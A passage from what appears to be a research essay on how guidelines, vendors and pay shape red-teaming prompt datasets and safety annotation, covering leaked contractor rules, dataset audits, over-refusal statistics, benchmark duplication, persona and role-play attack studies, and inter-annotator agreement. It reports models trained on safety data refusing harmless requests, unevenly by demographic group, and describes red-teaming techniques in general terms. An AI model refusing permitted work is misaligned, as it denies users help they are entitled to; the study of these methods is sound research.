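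Many of the rules pair something a chatbot should refuse to do with something similar that it may do. It should refuse to explain how the user could break into an office building, but it may describe in general terms how people do so. It may not give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun, but it may discuss how manufacturers make guns. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but it may tell an inoffensive joke about gay people, because the user could be looking for harmless humour.

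Pairs like these help an annotator more than a definition alone, because they show which of two similar requests the model may answer and which it should refuse. They also make the prompt writer's wording very important. If a writer phrases most questions about burglary as questions about what burglars do, the dataset will be full of prompts the model is allowed to answer and will do little to test whether it refuses the ones it should refuse.

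Other rules leave less room for judgement. Medical advice is "always prohibited", and the chatbot should refer the user to a professional. But if a user asks whether two drugs are dangerous together, the annotator still has to decide whether a warning counts as medical advice.

After relaxing its rules, Surge told workers in the introduction to the file that if they were marking things they personally considered fine as unsafe, "you may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Surge was asking them to check their reading of the rules against their own sense of what is acceptable. The passage encourages this check only when it would make workers more lenient, and not when they find a permitted answer disturbing.

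Surge took the file down after Inc. contacted it. A spokesperson said the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", with deliberately provocative examples. Inc. reported that the file was last updated in July 2024, a year before its article, and described it as guidance for contract workers. These accounts conflict on whether contractors used the file, and rules they never used would not be evidence of their discretion. The technology site Futurism also covered the file but relied on Inc. for its contents, so its report does not settle the dispute. It noted that "illegal" is a vague standard when laws differ between countries, the same problem that the cannabis prompts raised.

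Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher who studies digital labour, told Inc. that what a chatbot may say is generally "a very murky, gray zone" for such workers. They have to tell from a prompt whether the user is curious or dangerous. If the user hasn't given enough information to make this clear, they can't find the answer even in 83 pages of instructions.

A second Surge file shows a different weakness in central control. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* describes a spreadsheet of sources for people working on Claude. The spreadsheet allowed Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and barred *The New York Times* and Reddit. Tom’s Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that the file was in an open Google Drive folder until the reporters asked about it. Anthropic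 said it had not known of the list and that a vendor had made it "without our involvement".

The spreadsheet covers sources for ordinary answers, not adversarial prompts, but safety work has the same chain of command. Toloka and Alice.io both wrote their own guidelines for safety prompts, as described earlier, and a vendor that does this can fill a gap in the client's policy without telling the client. The person writing prompts may then have very little discretion even when the developer's own rules are loose. If a dataset is oddly narrow, the cause could be a decision by someone at the vendor whom neither the developer nor the worker has met.

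These leaks are a poor basis for generalising about the industry. Surge's files became public because the company left them open, as its competitor Scale AI did with training documents in 2025. Firms with better security, and perhaps better guidelines, don't appear in the record. Reporters also tend to quote the strangest rules in a long file, though workers may have spent most of their day on the dull ones.

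### A ban that contractors broke

People do not always follow written rules. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that firms had dismissed contractors for using AI on work meant to improve OpenAI's models. The article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Some of those projects had more than 10,000 contractors.

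The rules clearly banned contractors from using AI for their work, and the people who checked that work could not use it either, even for grammar or translation. Two of the three contractors said firms had let people go for breaking the ban. Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work, and explained that they had "needed a little boost". Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said it employs people for their expertise and judgement and removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

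Enforcing the ban took a lot of judgement. Reviewers looked for repeated words, punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work. The instructions ruled out detection software as unreliable and required reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers posted doubtful examples in a chat channel and asked each other whether AI had written them. They were not allowed to tell workers what had aroused suspicion, in case the workers learned to hide it. An innocent worker whose style resembled a chatbot's would find it hard to defend themselves.

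The workers in these reports rated and reviewed; they did not write adversarial prompts. An earlier article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes one of the projects in more detail. Contractors read a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarised what the user wanted, and rated and criticised several possible replies. If they met a task "with potential safety concerns", they had to pass it on. They therefore did not have to handle the difficult cases themselves, but they still had to recognise them.

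The project did involve safety in a broader sense, since contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. Chalkidis classes the second aim under harmlessness and links flattery mainly to truthfulness. But there is no evidence here that AI secretly wrote any safety prompts.

The case is still relevant to prompt writers because they work through similar vendors and a chatbot could save them time too. A worker who asked one for fifty prompts about drugs would be letting it choose the drug, the speaker and the disguise, while the client believed it had bought fifty human judgements. Some teams have models write prompts with the client's knowledge, as Toloka did, and people can then check whether the prompts are too similar.

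Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox about paying no attention and choosing responses at random, or deliberately picking the worst. No guideline would have revealed this sabotage, but the account comes from one anonymous person. The reports do not establish how often contractors break the rules. The closest they come to a figure is one contractor's remark that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which does not include those who broke the rules without being caught.

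## What released datasets reveal about writers' choices

Researchers can learn about prompt writers' choices from a released dataset even when they can't interview the writers or read their instructions. They can see how many people contributed, which subjects the writers favoured and how often they repeated themselves. This section starts with the dataset from Anthropic's 169-word request to "make the AI behave badly", because the company released details about the workers along with the conversations.

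### Fifty people wrote most of the attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks made between November 2021 and June 2022, each a conversation with a model. The attacks came from 324 crowd workers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from the freelance platform Upwork. The models are long obsolete, but later projects have kept reusing the prompts.

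Upwork reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking, terrorism and animal abuse were rarer. The reviewers chose from 20 tags that the researchers had compiled from academic taxonomies, industry moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations. They still often chose "Other", so even a fairly careful list left out much of what the attack writers had thought of.

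About 50 of the 324 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. This concentration can be measured by the effective number of writers, which is one divided by the sum of the workers' squared shares of the attacks. The effective number would be 324 if everyone had written equally often and close to 1 if one person had written nearly everything.

The 50 and 80% figures are not enough for an exact answer, so suppose that the 50 busiest workers all wrote the same amount, and that the other 274 did too. Each busy worker then has a share of 1.6% (about 623 attacks), and each of the others has 0.073% (about 28). The sum of squares is

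50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073² ≈ 0.01295,

and 1 ÷ 0.01295 ≈ 77.

The true figure must be lower than this unless the shares within each group were equal, because unequal shares increase the sum of squares. If ten of the 50 had written half of all the attacks, the effective number would be about 37. The public file identifies each worker by an anonymous number, so anyone can calculate the exact figure for the released data.

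The dataset's authorship is therefore at most about a quarter as varied as "324 workers" suggests. Because Anthropic didn't define harm, the busiest workers' ideas of it dominate both the prompts and the judgements of which reply was more harmful. In the simplified calculation, each of the busiest workers has about 22 times as much influence as each of the rest.

But the effective number doesn't reflect how different the workers were, and 77 very different people could cover a wider range of harms than 324 similar ones. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, about 82% were white, roughly two-thirds had a degree and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so it can't establish whether the 50 busiest workers were typical. Ganguli and colleagues checked that the busiest workers had not distorted their main results, but those results concern which models were hardest to attack,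 not which harms people chose.

### Gaps with several possible causes

No worker tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions but left it out to encourage creativity. They also suspect that showing the task to more experts might have produced such attacks. The gap could thus come from the instructions, the choice of workers or the workers' own ideas, so it doesn't establish that the workers thought code was harmless.

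Child abuse is rare in the dataset, possibly because the instructions told workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Some workers reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, changing only the target and the insults' first letter. Workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues blame the repetition on this incentive to work quickly.

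Filtering also changed the dataset. The researchers found a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information. Before releasing the data, they removed conversations that software had flagged as containing details such as addresses, phone numbers or identity numbers. The public file therefore contains fewer privacy attacks than the writers attempted, and someone counting them could wrongly conclude that the writers had neglected privacy.

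To find out why a dataset has gaps or repetition, researchers need the instructions, the pay rates and a record of what reviewers removed. The remedy depends on the cause. Adding a sentence to the guideline might have produced some attacks involving code, but it would not have stopped workers from rushing.

### What the Helpful and Harmless data taught models

Anthropic also let crowd workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves when it built the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Workers asked for advice or assistance to create the "helpful" part, and tried to provoke harmful replies to create the "harmless" part. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset, which developers had by then used to train more than 200 models.

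The researchers used software to group the provocative prompts into ten topics, including racist language, theft, drugs, violence and privacy. One group contained irrelevant prompts, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. Some workers wrote about alphabet soup and others about violent crime. The dataset has no labels for severity, so these prompts count equally.

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful, roughly a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. In 44.5%, the model had merely failed, for instance by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. Only one researcher judged each reply and nobody checked the judgement, so the percentages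 are approximate. They are also weak evidence of the workers' judgement, because workers had to choose one of two replies even when both were bad.

The audit found that words for some groups of people, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", were more common in the prompts of the harmless part, where people were trying to provoke the model, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in those of the helpful part. To see whether this skew affected models' behaviour, Chehbouni and colleagues took three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training and trained three versions of each. One version was trained on the helpful part, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset minus every example whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms. They then tested all the versions on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to catch models that refuse harmless requests.

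| Model | Type of prompt | Refused after helpful part only | Refused after full dataset | Refused after removal of identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Harmless | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 | Harmful | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Harmless | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia | Harmful | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Harmless | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT | Harmful | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

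The harmless part of the data made the models refuse many more harmful requests, as intended, but also many harmless ones. Another test used prompts about discrimination that differed only in the group they mentioned. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older". Removing the identity terms from training reduced refusals for nearly every group.

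This is good evidence that a skew in the prompts can become unequal treatment of users. However, removing the identity terms also shrank the dataset and made the models refuse fewer harmful prompts, so part of the improvement may come from less safety training. For Pythia, removing them did not reduce refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in confused replies. The models probably learned some of that confusion from the failed replies that workers had preferred.

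*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a case study of Meta's Llama 2, also found that safety measures reduced helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. Llama 2 was a widely used commercial model, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to small models. The study does not trace the pattern to particular prompts.

### How harmless details cause refusals

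Identity terms are one case of a wider problem. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model remove the harmful part of prompts from a training set and keep the rest. For example, a prompt about burgling an office filing cabinet became one about getting documents out of it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts before safety training, and 71.4% after training on the harmful prompts mixed with ordinary ones. It still refused 45.4% after the researchers reworded the harmless prompts to be much less like the originals.

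A prompt writer's incidental choices can affect what a model learns, and no guideline could list them all in advance. For example, if most of the drug prompts in a dataset use a school essay as a pretext, a model trained on them might learn to associate students with harmful requests.

Dataset makers can correct for this afterwards, however. Xue and colleagues added 248 harmless prompts based on the harmful ones, in place of about 22,000 general-purpose examples. The Llama 3 model's refusals of school-level maths problems fell from 96% to 1%. Its protection weakened somewhat, with attack success rates on three harmful benchmarks rising from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the stock refusal statements in training responses also contribute to needless refusals, so prompt writers are not solely responsible for them.

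### Alarming words and near-copies

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), researchers at the data company Labelbox, examined the most frequent words and short phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. They found an unusual number of openly alarming expressions, including words for stealing and hacking and the phrase "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely incriminate themselves like this, and that a model may refuse such prompts because of the wording alone.

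A list of frequent phrases shows how these benchmarks are worded, but not how real wrongdoers write. Some people do ask outright, and for AILuminate, MLCommons deliberately included a naive imaginary user who does so, so blunt prompts are a reasonable part of a safety test. They become a problem when they make up most of it, because a good score is then weak evidence of how the model would respond to a politely worded request.

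Golchin and Wetter also measured repetition by scoring how similar each prompt was to every other prompt in the same benchmark. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-copy at a similarity of 0.95, and over 11% had an almost exact copy at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, while nearly 94% were unique in an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at that threshold, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems.

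The comparison with maths problems may be a little unfair, since short instructions about crime could resemble one another more than word problems do. But the near-copies at 0.95 and above are a real weakness in so small a benchmark. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, and counting that one pass several times will make the attack success rate look too good. The rate could also look too bad if the model fails on a repeated request.

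*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeats its prompts on purpose. Its 333,963 labelled entries cover 99,734 different question-answer pairs, which come from only 16,851 different prompts. On average, each prompt has about six answers, and each answer has just over three labels. This is a sensible way to compare answers and measure how often annotators disagree, but treating the number of entries as the number of harmful requests overstates the latter about twentyfold. These counts cover only exact repeats, so they don't show whether many of the prompts are rewordings, as one of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees complained.

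### Old choices in new datasets

Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails from more than 28,000 existing prompts, taken from Anthropic's red-team data and one other source. They kept only the first question of each conversation, added context where the question seemed too short, and had another model write new answers. This removed anything a worker had built up over several turns but kept the subjects the workers had picked. For the 14 harm categories, they also drew heavily on earlier research, including that of Ganguli and colleagues.

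It is easy to lose track of where reused prompts came from. In a table of widely used datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe BeaverTails as based on OpenAI jailbreak prompts and community red teaming, and do not mention Anthropic's data. The account by Ji and colleagues is more reliable because they made the dataset. A researcher who relied on the table could test a model on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's prompts and mistake the two results for independent evidence.

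Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 reused older entries, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. One of the 2024 datasets, QHarm, comes entirely from the harmless part of Anthropic's data. Reuse also preserves the field's bias towards English, the only language in 113 of the 144 datasets they reviewed.

The interviewees who adopted a dataset's definitions of harm along with its prompts were following common practice. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 53 used an existing harm taxonomy and four proposed their own. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

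The review also includes an experiment in which an inherited list of categories affected the results. Wan and colleagues used several tools to score the same replies to AdvBench prompts. One of the researchers had judged 48 replies to be successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no category for misinformation, missed 35 of them, and 23 of those were replies to requests for misinformation.

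Datasets differ in their blind spots. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five open benchmarks in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* and found six broad kinds of harm, which the benchmarks covered very unevenly. One from the company Gretel concentrated on privacy, while another, WildGuardMix, emphasised self-harm. Using several datasets can fill some gaps if they do not all derive from the same source.

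### Which datasets researchers still use

Researchers still use both AdvBench and BeaverTails. Wan and colleagues ran all 520 AdvBench prompts for their November 2026 paper. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which tries to replace flat refusals with constructive alternatives, used AdvBench and 625 unsafe examples from BeaverTails. *CRAFT* (2026) used BeaverTails to test how well models classify harmful conversations. Researchers may therefore still be judging whether new methods look safe partly by using some of the questions that Anthropic's crowd workers thought up in 2021 and 2022.

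HarmBench is also still in use: Golchin and Wetter tested models on it in 2026, and *AprielGuard* (2025) used it to evaluate a safety filter. Recent direct use of the Helpful and Harmless dataset is harder to confirm. Wan and colleagues found it among the sources of harm categories in the papers they reviewed, but their search ended in June 2025.

Developers of leading models rely much less on these public datasets. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues examined the release documents for 29 such models and found results on Anthropic's red-team data for only three. The documents reported safety results for 16 models, 11 of which were tested on private datasets. Outsiders cannot count the writers or the repetitions in those datasets.

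## Experiments that change the instructions

Anthropic's crowd workers never tried to get harmful computer code, and their instructions never mentioned it. To test whether a mention would have mattered, researchers would have to give comparable writers different instructions and compare what they wrote. Feffer and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind in 2026, but their writers were AI models.

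### Forty-five versions of five instructions

The experiment began with the five real sets of instructions compared earlier, all from exercises with people. GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small language model, rewrote each set, changing the requested harm but keeping the structure.

The harms fell into three domains, which were loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. For each domain, the instructions described the target at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least specific version asked for physical harm in general, and the middle version asked for loss of life. The most specific version also asked for loss of life and gave making a particular poison as an example. Combining five templates, three domains and three levels gave 45 sets of instructions.

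The same model then acted as the prompt writer and wrote 100 prompts from each set. The prompts did not work as first written, so software revised them repeatedly based on the replies they drew. Feffer and colleagues ran all 4,500 prompts against five models with downloadable weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Technical failures reduced the number of attacks available for analysis to 20,812. The writer, the revision method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

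| Property of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Least specific | 18.3% |
| | Middle | 16.1% |
| | Most specific | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples | Included | 21.7% |
| | Not included | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | Included | 15.1% |
| | Not included | 18.7% |

Raw percentages can mislead, because some models are easier to attack than others and some harms are easier to draw out. The researchers therefore used a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each target model, harm domain and template its own starting level and then estimates how much each property of the instructions changes the odds of success. After this adjustment, all four properties still made a detectable difference, and short instructions did better than long ones. The evidence was strongest for length and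 weakest for definitions, which only just met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.042).

The four properties together explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Feffer and colleagues also estimated that a typical change of harm domain multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, which would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20%. For a typical change of target model, they estimated a multiplier of 1.31, which would raise the same rate to about 21%. They conclude that the choice of harm to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of model to test.

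### Weak points in the simulations

The average success rate recovered at the most specific level of instruction only because of psychological harm, where the rates were 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7% as the instructions became more specific. In the other two domains the rate fell at each step, possibly because naming a notorious danger triggers a model's defences. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5% once the instructions mentioned loss of life.

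However, each domain had only one middle topic and one specific example. For autonomy, the middle topic was copyright, which differs from autonomy in subject as well as level of detail, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

The findings on examples and definitions have a similar weakness. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute templates contained examples, so the comparison is between two templates and three others, no matter how many thousands of attacks they produced. Only the Meta and AI Security Institute templates contained definitions. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that any other feature peculiar to those templates, such as their tone, could have caused the difference. The statistics for length and detail also look more certain than they should. Both properties varied only between the 45 sets of instructions, but the mixed model had no separate baseline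 for each set, so it treated 100 prompts from the same set much like 100 independent observations.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with an unnamed leading proprietary model. When they added it as a sixth target, all four effects kept their direction in the combined results. In attacks on that model alone, length no longer made a detectable difference. The new model was so much harder to attack that a typical change of target now multiplied or divided the odds of success by about 5.7, enough to move a 17% success rate up to 54% or down to 3.5%. The claim that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model therefore holds only among models with similarly weak defences.

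The researchers also used the proprietary model to rewrite the instructions and write the attacks. Its attacks succeeded more often, and the effects of length and detail remained. The effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the template, but became significant again when they dropped the adjustment. They had a technical reason for dropping it, because examples and definitions never vary within a template, which makes their effects hard to separate from the template's. But without the adjustment, any difference between templates could be mistaken for an effect of examples or definitions.

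The biggest limitation is that no people took part. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions lower the success rate because formal wording about harm can trigger a model's own safety training. A human prompt writer has no such training, and might use a definition to think of more cases. Human writers would also avoid some of the simulated writer's mistakes. In its first drafts, it tried to expose a threat to autonomy by asking for an explanation of climate change, and copyright violations by asking, in separate prompts, for a coffee-shop logo and the first page of the US Constitution. A paid writer who submitted these drafts would probably have been told to redo them, though the later revisions may have fixed some.

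The simulations are good evidence that an organiser who automates red teaming should test several versions of the instructions, but weak evidence about what a contractor would do with a longer guideline. Feffer and colleagues largely agree, and hope their work will lead to studies with people.

### Human writers under varied instructions

The largest comparable exercise with people is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 8,360 conversations between 225 red teamers and a company model. Software wrote a new instruction for each conversation by filling a template with random values. Each instruction specified which rule of the safety policy to break, how openly hostile to be and what everyday use to imitate, such as looking for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a group defined by race, gender or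 both. The red teamers chose the topic themselves. They were paid for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

Weidinger and colleagues compared up to 4,000 of these conversations with similar numbers from Anthropic's red-team data and the DEF CON challenge, both of which used more open instructions. Software sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by meaning. The most common subjects in STAR were gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, in line with its instructions. Anthropic's workers focused on crime and sexual stories, while DEF CON participants focused on passwords, personal data and questions about how the model was trained. The researchers conclude that open instructions did not produce broader coverage than specific ones.

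Their own counts don't quite support this. The formula for the effective number of writers also works for topics, using each cluster's share of the conversations instead of each writer's share of the attacks. It gives about 7.4 effective topics for STAR, 8.3 for Anthropic and 10.3 for DEF CON. The open exercises spread somewhat more widely, though the measure is crude because several clusters overlap. STAR was also aimed at a narrower area, and its attacks were spread fairly evenly across most of the groups it named. The better conclusion is that specific instructions gave the organisers more control over where people looked.

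As Weidinger and colleagues say, even that comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the three exercises used different writers and models. Unlike the simulations, though, it includes a sample of conversations that real users had flagged as bad. Of those 3,165 conversations, 426 fell into a cluster about software and image analysis. That cluster also contained eleven conversations from DEF CON, one from Anthropic and none from STAR, partly because STAR's red teamers could not upload files. An exercise can cover its own list of harms evenly and still miss problems that users run into.

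STAR contains one controlled comparison of writers. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders made the other half. Their success rates did not differ significantly.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise on university stereotypes behind the KAIST template. Twenty people spent 45 minutes on it and could consult cards describing six strategies. The researchers illustrated the cards with unrelated subjects to avoid steering anyone, but 37 of the 82 attacks still used role-play. One participant used it in five of eight attacks and mostly changed who was speaking. People tended to reuse whatever had worked. Participants also asked for examples closer to the task, which might have helped them but could have made the attacks more alike. Everyone had access to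 the cards, so nobody knows how varied the attacks would have been without them.

Evidence from other writing tasks supports the worry about examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions behind 14 datasets for testing language skills and found that, on average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one short word pattern. Crowd workers can easily notice such a pattern and repeat it in their own writing. If the only two examples in a drug guideline are questions from students, many of the prompts people write for the dataset may also be questions from students.

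In *CulturalTeaming* (2024), Chiu, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 45 participants to two groups. Both groups wrote multiple-choice questions about cultural customs, hoping a model would answer them wrong, and could test each question on a model and revise it. One group had fixed descriptions of ways to make a question harder, while the other had a model that drafted questions and suggested changes to them. The group with the model's help agreed more strongly that the system sparked their creativity (4.19 against 3.58 on the survey scale), but their questions were only slightly harder. Nine models answered 51.4% of them correctly on average, compared with 54.3% for the other group.

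Chinese culture was the subject of 32% of the 252 questions, although the dataset spans 34 cultures. The researchers recruited participants at one academic institution, and the participants drew on their own experience, so better hints would probably not have corrected that imbalance. The study also concerned knowledge of customs, not safety, and it varied the help people received while working more than the rules they had to follow.

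A persona, a short description of an imaginary person, is another kind of guidance. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, observed 11 industry practitioners who already tested AI systems. Each spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts unaided, then about ten using lists of risks and attack styles, then about thirty writing personas from which software generated new prompts. All were surprised by some of the results and said they would not have thought of those directions. Because everyone did the stages in the same order, practice and the longer final stage could explain part of any improvement.

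Ten of the 11 participants based at least one persona on themselves, usually with details such as hobbies. People hesitated to make prompts more harmful when writing as themselves, and went further when writing as an invented character. One said that writing "I" had "felt too close and I kept pulling back". A guideline that asks writers to draw on their own lives might therefore make prompts more believable but also, unintentionally, milder.

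### Attack success is not coverage

Most of these studies judge instructions at least partly by how often the resulting prompts work. That measure is sensible for someone who wants to break into a single system, but a safety dataset also needs to cover as much as possible of the range of harms that matter. Instructions that improve either the success rate or the coverage can make the other worse.

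Suppose writers following a guideline produce ten prompts on each of ten crimes. A model fails on half of the fraud prompts and a tenth of the rest, so the attack success rate is 14%. The organiser then adds several successful fraud prompts to the guideline as examples, and the writers produce 91 prompts about fraud and one about each of the other crimes. The rate rises to about 46%, although the model is no more dangerous than before. The dataset now contains almost no information about the other nine crimes.

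Something similar could happen without any examples. Ganguli and colleagues found that attacks involving lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded more often than attacks in the other common categories, perhaps because they were subtler. Writers paid for successful attacks would have a reason to write more of this kind.

In their automated experiments, Deng and colleagues measured the variety of attacks as well as their success. A model rewrote HarmBench prompts with and without a persona, and the researchers averaged the results over six target models. Without a persona, 15.3% of attacks succeeded and the variety score was 0.592. A fixed persona of someone who distorts history raised success to 25.7%, but variety fell to 0.580. A yoga instructor persona lowered success to 13.3% and raised variety to 0.633. When software invented a suitable expert for each prompt, success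 rose to 22.3% and variety to 0.632, so organisers can sometimes increase both.

The variety score only measures how many words the prompts share, so fifty differently worded requests for help with fraud would score well. Counting harm categories is better, but the count doesn't show when risks outside the list are missing. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues noticed this problem with reused datasets.

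A low success rate can also result from good guidance. In the simulations, definitions might have lowered the rate by keeping the writer to the assigned harm and ruling out easy successes with other harms. Feffer and colleagues did not measure coverage, so their results can't confirm or exclude this. The rate will also be low when the model under test is well defended, even if the prompts are excellent.

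### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned different guidelines to paid writers of safety prompts and measured the resulting coverage, but researchers have used a similar method for question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions either normally or while trying to fool a model. Models trained on the trick questions usually did better on other trick questions but worse on a diverse set of tests. This is another reason not to judge prompts only by whether they defeat a model.

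Researchers could run a version for safety data by recruiting 200 writers through a vendor and dividing them into four groups. Everyone would receive the same short task, such as testing the rule about illegal drugs. The first group would get only the task, the second would also get definitions, the third would get examples, and the fourth would get both. Hourly pay, time and the target model would be the same for all. To avoid the problem with the simulations, the researchers would need several wordings of each guideline, so that one odd template could not determine the result.

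People who did not know which guideline a writer had received would then sort the prompts by drug, speaker, purpose and type of harm, and record anything that fitted no category. The main outcome would be the number of distinct situations in a fixed number of prompts from each group, and attack success would be secondary. The researchers could also check how many of the problems reported by real users already appeared in the prompts.

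The number of writers would matter more than the number of prompts, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. If each writer produces *m* prompts and the correlation between prompts by the same writer is *r*, then *n* prompts are worth roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With 200 writers, 100 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, the 20,000 prompts would be worth about 1,835. Doubling the number of writers would double that figure, while doubling each writer's output would barely change it.

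Such an experiment could also measure how much discretion a guideline removes. If definitions led the 50 writers in a group to choose much the same drugs, speakers and purposes, they would have settled choices previously left to individuals. If the writers' prompts still differed as much as those written without definitions, most of that discretion would remain. The two results would have different implications for centralised governance, but the attack success rate could be high in either case.

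## Measuring the latitude left to safety annotators

Discretion is easier to measure in labelling than in prompt writing, because a researcher can have a hundred people judge the same response.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of responses that two annotators label alike. It overstates their consistency when nearly everything gets the same label. Suppose two annotators each label 90 of 100 responses safe and 10 unsafe. They agree that 84 are safe and 4 are unsafe, so their agreement is 88%. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

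Cohen's kappa, a standard score for two annotators, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two people label 100 responses, agree on 88, and each call 50 safe and 50 unsafe, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. The same twelve disagreements would give a lower kappa if both people had called most responses safe, so it is risky to compare kappas from datasets with very different shares of unsafe responses. Fleiss's kappa makes a similar correction for larger groups.

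A low score can result from error, an unclear rule or a difference of values. For example, if a response warns that two drugs are dangerous together, an annotator might give it the same "unsafe" label because they misread it, because the guideline doesn't say whether a warning counts as help, or because they believe chatbots shouldn't discuss drug-taking at all.

Whether disagreements cluster on the same texts is one clue to how much latitude annotators have. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with human annotators mostly on texts that also divided the humans, and disagreed more with one another on those texts. The study attributes much of this to ambiguity in the text or the written coding rules. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because careless mistakes would be more scattered. But the pattern can't show whether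 people disagreed because a rule was unclear or because their values differed, since models that learned from human writing could reproduce both kinds of disagreement.

High agreement between annotators can be misleading. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that workers in insecure jobs often give the label they think the client wants, to avoid losing money. When they do, their agreement measures how well they guess what the client wants.

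### Guidelines that impose a view or invite one

Whether disagreement between annotators is a problem depends on what the task designer wanted. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Prescriptive guidelines tell annotators to apply one view, whatever they think themselves, which suits a company that wants a model to enforce its policy. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own views, which suits a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful or unsafe.

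To compare the two, the researchers randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
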